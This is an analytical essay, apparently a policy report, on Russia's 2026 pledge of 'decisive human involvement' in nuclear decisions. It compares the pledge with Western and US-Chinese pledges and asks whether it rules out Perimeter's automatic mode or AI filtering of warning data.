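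**"In the field of nuclear weapons"** is the broadest and vaguest of the four descriptions. It could cover warning, targeting, storage and launch, but Russia's statement does not require people to be decisive at every step. If a computer sent the president a false warning that nobody had checked, it would break the 2022 pledge. Russia could argue that its own statement still held because the president made the final decision.

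Read literally, **"on an ongoing basis"** rules out a system in which people make one decisive choice and machines do the rest. If a president sent the preliminary command with Perimeter in automatic mode and then died, his involvement would have been decisive, since nothing could have happened without it, but not ongoing. The phrase may instead mean only that the policy is permanent, in which case automatic mode could be compatible with it.

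The phrase "strict control at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership" is difficult to apply to Perimeter in either mode, since those leaders would be dead or cut off. If officers in a reserve post then decided to launch, people would be making the decision, but the highest leadership would not be in control. The phrase therefore either describes normal conditions or treats authorization given in advance as control. If advance authorization counts as control when officers decide to launch, it could also count when a machine does.

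The report also says that control over Russian nuclear weapons is centralized in all cases and that Russia does not transfer it "to anyone". Like the deterrence policy's clause on centralized command, this statement is probably about the weapons in Belarus, so "anyone" likely means another state and not Russian officers.

The report is in tension with Russia's earlier objections. In 2025 Russia rejected the terms "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which it said only politicized the discussion of AI weapons. A year later it used "human involvement and judgment" to describe its own nuclear forces. It had also told the First Committee that commitments without agreed definitions would be speculative, yet its own statement contains no definitions. The two positions are compatible if Russia objects only to standards that others could use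 to judge it. Using the same words in its own report carries little risk for Russia, because it keeps the right to interpret them.

The resolution's second paragraph urged nuclear-weapon states to affirm human control publicly and to inform relevant forums. Russia voted against the resolution but later did something close to this in a report to the treaty's members. The report doesn't mention AI or explain how Russia puts the principle into practice. Russia also states in the report that it "does not view transparency in terms of absolute values", so a fuller explanation seems unlikely.

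### The review conference

The conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. Ambassador Andrey Belousov (not the defence minister of the same name) led Russia's delegation. His opening address on 29 April, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Belousov, 2026), included a message from Putin and referred members to the national report for how Russia implements the treaty. Neither the address nor the message mentioned AI or human involvement in nuclear decisions.

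Belousov had a more natural opportunity to mention human control on 5 May, when he spoke to the committee on nuclear disarmament. He recalled the January 2022 statement in which the five recognized nuclear powers undertook to prevent nuclear war, and accused the three Western ones of abandoning it. He did not say that Russia keeps people in charge of its weapons, although this would have supported his case that Russia acts responsibly. He argued that disarmament measures cannot succeed if they ignore political and military realities, which is close to Russia's reason for opposing the resolution on AI. Russia's leadership evidently approved the sentence in the report, but its chief delegate did not use it to seek an agreement in either speech.

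The conference ended on 22 May without a final document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had prepared four drafts and decided not to put the last one forward for adoption, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022. The reported disputes concerned Iran, North Korea and disarmament talks, with no sign that human control was an obstacle. Nothing in the drafts on AI became an agreed commitment, so Russia's statement remains unilateral.

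### After the conference

Russia explained its idea of human control again in a June 2026 working paper for UN consultations on military AI. It wrote that states determine the forms of control at the national level, and that these need not involve direct control (Russian Federation, 2026). It repeated its 2025 list of methods almost unchanged. Russia also objected to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the talks because it considers such categories subjective, although the first method on its own list is to make systems more reliable.

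The paper does not discuss nuclear weapons, and nothing indicates that Russia applies the list to nuclear command. If it did, Perimeter in automatic mode could count as under human control. Engineers could make it reliable and test it, planners could fix its targets in advance, and trained officers could switch it off until contact was lost. The national report sets a higher standard, because reliable equipment cannot supply human judgment. To understand what Russia has promised, an outsider would therefore need to know whether its diplomats mean the same thing by "human control" in both fields.

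It is unclear where they would have to answer that question. The June paper recommends discussing military AI in general in the expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission. Russia said in October 2025 that the nuclear powers should take the lead on nuclear command. But according to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia's national report rules out working on risk reduction through the group of five recognized nuclear states. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball finds that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how each would apply the "human in the loop" principle. Russia wants an agreed definition of human control before it accepts any international commitment, but it is not negotiating that definition with the other nuclear powers.

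## How Western analysts read Russia's silence and its 2026 statement

In May 2024 a senior American official publicly urged Russia and China to match the Western promise that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. China did so in a joint statement with the United States that November. This left Russia the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers without such a pledge, and analysts commonly described it that way until spring 2026.

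Russia was never completely silent. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) found Russia even less transparent than China, but she also found general agreement in Russian writing that people should play a central role in decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that Russia, in comments to the UN on military AI, described the human decision-maker as responsible for a decision to use force. Russia had not applied that principle to its nuclear forces in an official statement.

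### A welcome and a setback

The warmest reaction to Russia's 2026 statement came from *Messages from Moscow*, a post in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity. Its author is almost certainly Matthew Sharp, who worked on nuclear non-proliferation at the US State Department and National Security Council from 2009 to 2025 and is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reletter's *Strategic Simplicity* lists him as one of the newsletter's four writers. The post also refers to an argument its author had made elsewhere about better reporting among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Sharp (2026) makes in *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning*.

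Sharp called the statement "encouraging", partly because the alternative would be deeply troubling and partly because he hoped the review conference might agree on language about human control if Russia was now willing to discuss it. The Non-Aligned Movement, Brazil and a group of pro-disarmament states called the New Agenda Coalition had all asked for such language in their papers for the conference.

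The conference did not fulfil Sharp's hope. Tariq Rauf, a non-proliferation specialist, had compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph for diplomats in Vienna. In *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), he reports that Russia alone opposed language on AI in nuclear command in the earlier drafts, and insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". The conference president dropped the passage from the final version. Rauf does not reproduce the wording Russia rejected, so it might have asked for much more than Russia had already stated. Still, his account is the best available test of Sharp's hope.

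The dispute over AI did not cause the conference to fail. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the conference president named a paragraph about Iran as "a very important reason" for the impasse.

Other specialists paid the statement little attention. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, discussed Russia's national report at some length in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) but didn't mention human control. The Arms Control Association, however, counts Russia's sentence as a commitment, alongside those of India, Pakistan and the other four P5 states. It calls these commitments a "broad but loose consensus" because the governments share no definitions.

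### Why Russia might have stayed silent

The most alarming explanation is that Russia keeps an automatic launch option and does not want to disown it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best case for this, although it discusses why a state might automate and not why Russia had made no pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a country afraid of decapitation has a motive to automate its retaliation, and that claims of automation may be more credible from autocracies known to distrust their own military. Russian leaders constantly voice fear of decapitation, and Viktor Khalin says their equipment has an automatic mode.

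Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Fox News that integrating AI with nuclear command is at the top of Russia's list of goals. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) also described keeping a human in the loop as the Defence Ministry's guiding approach to research on uncrewed systems. The two remarks are compatible because software can advise a commander without launching anything, so the first is weak evidence for an automatic launch option.

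A government protecting such an option would either avoid a pledge or word it loosely. Russia avoided a pledge until 2026, and its statement that year is arguably a loosely worded one, so the statement doesn't rule out this explanation. But a government with no automatic option could easily have used the same wording, so the statement adds little support for it.

Another possibility is that Russia values uncertainty as a deterrent. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a similar idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people controlled the threatened attack, while others read that a system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

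Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made the parliamentarians nine points more willing to back down, even though on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates, and that this doubt led some to choose caution. The researchers conclude that a claim of automation can work without being fully believed, which gives states a reason to bluff.

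The experiment is only indirect evidence about Russia's silence. Respondents knew that the automated system existed, whereas Russia leaves outsiders to guess. The hypothetical system in the experiment also supports an invasion, while Perimeter exists to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Russia's statement reduces uncertainty a little, so Russia should not have made it if it valued uncertainty above all. One could reply that Russia reassured diplomats in a long report while its state media kept telling everyone else about automatic retaliation. Russia's warning in the report that an ill-considered policy of transparency could increase strategic risks gives this reply some support. But in a speech in October 2026 Putin praised an officer for doubting a machine, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted Washington to fear one.

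A third group of arguments concerns diplomacy. In *Messages from Moscow*, Sharp recalls that Russia used to refuse to discuss arms control unless the Ukraine issue was resolved in its favour. He is writing about arms control in general, but the argument also applies to a human-control pledge. If Russia had answered the American appeal of May 2024 with such a pledge, it would have done what Washington publicly asked while Washington was arming Ukraine.

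This explanation predicts that Russia would speak only in its own words and at a time of its choosing, which it did. The idea that Russia was withholding the pledge as a bargaining chip fits less well, because Russia made its statement during the war and received no visible concession in return. At most, it withheld something more valuable, its consent to a text agreed with others.

Resistance to Western initiatives is too narrow an explanation, however, because Mexico led the 2025 resolution that Russia opposed, Kazakhstan was among the sponsors, and a Vietnamese diplomat was responsible for the conference drafts. The Arms Control Association describes Russia's approach to regulating military AI as generally unilateral, which fits the record better. Russia is willing to describe its own practice, but it resists wording that other governments have written and could hold it to. That would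 explain why, within a few months, it voted against the resolution, made the statement in its national report and opposed the drafts.

It does not explain why Russia spoke in 2026, but Sokov's commentary for the European Leadership Network suggests a reason. He saw Russia arriving at the conference in a stronger position than a year earlier, with a chance to win support across the Global South. By including a sentence on human control, Russia gave many of those countries something they had asked for while giving up almost nothing. India had made a similar promise in February, and China had published another the previous November, so Russia's silence was becoming more conspicuous.

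The most innocent explanation for Russia's silence is that it considered a pledge redundant because its doctrine already says the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, an analysis of autonomous weapons, attributes a similar argument to Russia, that states need no further rules because existing law already makes identifiable people accountable for what weapons do. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, regards such pledges as easy for any government. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement by Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit", since national leaders are very unlikely to let a machine make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

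Russia's statement begins with the doctrine and the president's authority, then presents human involvement as existing practice. This structure supports the explanation that Russia thought the principle too obvious to state. But if that were its only reason, Russia should not have minded seeing the principle in a conference document. Its opposition to the drafts makes sense only if it also disliked the wording or the idea of a shared commitment.

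A more mundane possibility is that Russian officers and diplomats said nothing because they had no agreed vocabulary for AI, and so no text that both groups could accept. Oleg Shakirov surveyed Russian thinking, and he finds in his summary for the European Leadership Network that a lack of common language complicates discussions of AI even within a country. He proposes adding AI terms to the glossary of nuclear terms that the five powers already share. Leaving AI out of the 2026 statement avoided the problem. This explanation is plausible, but there is no evidence of a drafting dispute in Moscow.

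### Why silence is weak evidence

Each of these motives would have produced the same silence, so the silence alone could not reveal which of them was at work. Suppose an observer in 2025 thought that four motives were equally likely: an automatic option, deliberate uncertainty, resistance to other countries' texts, and redundancy. Suppose also that the chance of Russia staying silent was 90 percent under each of the first two, 80 percent under the third and 70 percent under the last. Observing the silence should then raise the probability of the automatic option from 25 percent to

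90 ÷ (90 + 90 + 80 + 70) = 27 percent.

The numbers are invented, but the change would be similarly small with any numbers under which every motive usually leads to silence. The motives can also coexist, since a president could want to keep an automatic option, enjoy the uncertainty and resent American lectures.

China and France show that official silence can be misleading. In 2023 Saltini found that China had not officially addressed AI's role in nuclear weapons systems, yet a year later Xi Jinping affirmed human control. France had joined the 2022 pledge, but its officials rarely discussed AI in connection with nuclear weapons. Few people would infer from this that France had automated its nuclear launch decisions. Saltini attributes the officials' reticence partly to a view that the technology was too immature, and partly to a conservative tradition in which raising the subject could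 seem a departure from established deterrence.

Russia has a known system, Perimeter, for retaliating without its leaders, so analysts had more reason to be suspicious of its silence. But their suspicion came from Perimeter, and the missing pledge added little to it.

### What the statement would exclude

Russia's promise of "decisive human involvement and judgment" would clearly exclude a machine that started a nuclear war without anyone's authorization. It is much less clear whether the promise excludes the three arrangements that matter most in Russia's case. The table compares the promise with the two earlier pledges.

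| Arrangement | Russia, 2026 | United States, Britain and France, 2022 | United States and China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers may launch if the leadership is dead | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Leaders switch on automatic mode in a crisis | Arguably allows it | Excludes it on a plain reading | Arguably allows it |
| AI filters warning data before people see it | Allows it | Allows it only under human control | Allows it |

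**Pre-delegation to officers.** *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes Perimeter as a system for transferring launch authority to a lower-level official. Because that official may exercise human judgment, Russia could claim decisive human involvement in the ordinary sense of the words. The phrase about strict control by the highest leadership fits only if authorization given in advance counts as control.

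The other pledges have the same gap, because they distinguish between people and machines but not between a president and a colonel. Britain went further in 2022 and promised "human political control" of its weapons "at all times". Yet if an attack destroyed London, a British submarine commander would open a letter of instructions from a prime minister who was probably dead. Britain can call that political control only if instructions given in advance count, and Russia would need the same argument for Perimeter.

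If Russia's leaders switched Perimeter to automatic mode as war approached and then died in an attack, Russia could still describe their involvement as decisive, because they had turned the system on. They would also have exercised judgment, but about the crisis rather than the attack.

Russia could claim to comply despite the ambiguous phrase "on an ongoing basis", because in the version that Kimball quotes, the phrase comes directly after the verb "ensures", where it more naturally describes a permanent policy than uninterrupted human involvement. Most people reading the sentence would still feel misled if they later learned about the switch.

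The Western pledge of 2022 is much harder to reconcile with automatic mode. It covers all actions critical to informing and executing a decision, but in this example no human would be involved when the sensors detected explosions or when the command missiles launched. The United States repeated the substance of its pledge in 2026 and added the words "in all cases".

The American-Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could argue that its leaders had made that decision when they turned the switch. In a November 2025 white paper, China also called for human control of all relevant weapons systems to prevent unauthorized actions, but a launch that the leadership had programmed in advance would be authorized.

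To rule out Perimeter's automatic mode, Russia would have to promise that any launch will require a person's approval, given after the attack has begun. Russia could keep the rest of Perimeter, because officers in a reserve post could still retaliate under such a promise.

If AI filters the warning data and the president still makes the decision, Russia's statement would hold even if the warning was false. Moscow's missile defences divide the work in the same way. According to Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, the Don-2N radar automatically tracks more than 100 complex ballistic targets, but operators press the button to launch interceptors. Their decision depends on what the system has shown them.

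Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks the agreement on human control overshadows this problem. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he warns that AI may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes the same gap in the American-Chinese statement, so Russia's statement is no weaker on this point than the one China joined.

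The Western pledge covers more because it includes "informing" a decision, but it leaves some of the gap open. For example, software could examine 10,000 sensor readings and pass five to an officer. If the officer checks all five, a person is involved in everything that reaches the president, but nobody has looked at the other 9,995, which might have shown that a fault caused the five. Whether this counts as human control depends on how much of the filtering the officer understands and can override, and none of the pledges sets a standard for that.

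Saltini found that all five governments see value in AI for early warning and decision support, which gives them a reason to leave this use of AI open. In her project's exercises with experts from the five countries, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI during a crisis. But the exercises also suggested that leaders would more readily accept AI advice that matched their existing beliefs. A president who expected an attack might therefore be the least likely to question a false warning.

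Saltini had recommended that the five powers use their national reports to explain how they manage the risks of AI. Russia's report stated a principle but described no safeguards. Kimball proposes a specific safeguard, keeping AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent faulty software from launching missiles by itself, but the software could still mislead the president, who would receive its warnings when deciding whether to launch.
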